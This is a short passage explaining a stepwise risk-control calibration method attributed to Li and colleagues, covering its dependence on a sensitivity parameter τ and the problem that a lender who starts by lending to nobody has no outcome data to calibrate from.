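Li and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the risk stays at or below α at every step. The final λ is also not much more cautious than necessary. Both results depend on τ. They acknowledge that the true sensitivity is usually unknown, so a designer has to estimate it from knowledge of the field. If τ is too low, a step may push the risk above α, and if it is too high, the process takes many small steps, each of which requires a new set of cases.

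The third step also has the same problem as the factory with its fixed belt speed, because a bank that starts by lending to nobody has no record of how any loan would have turned out. It would have to make some loans at random, and accept the losses, before it could calibrate anything.
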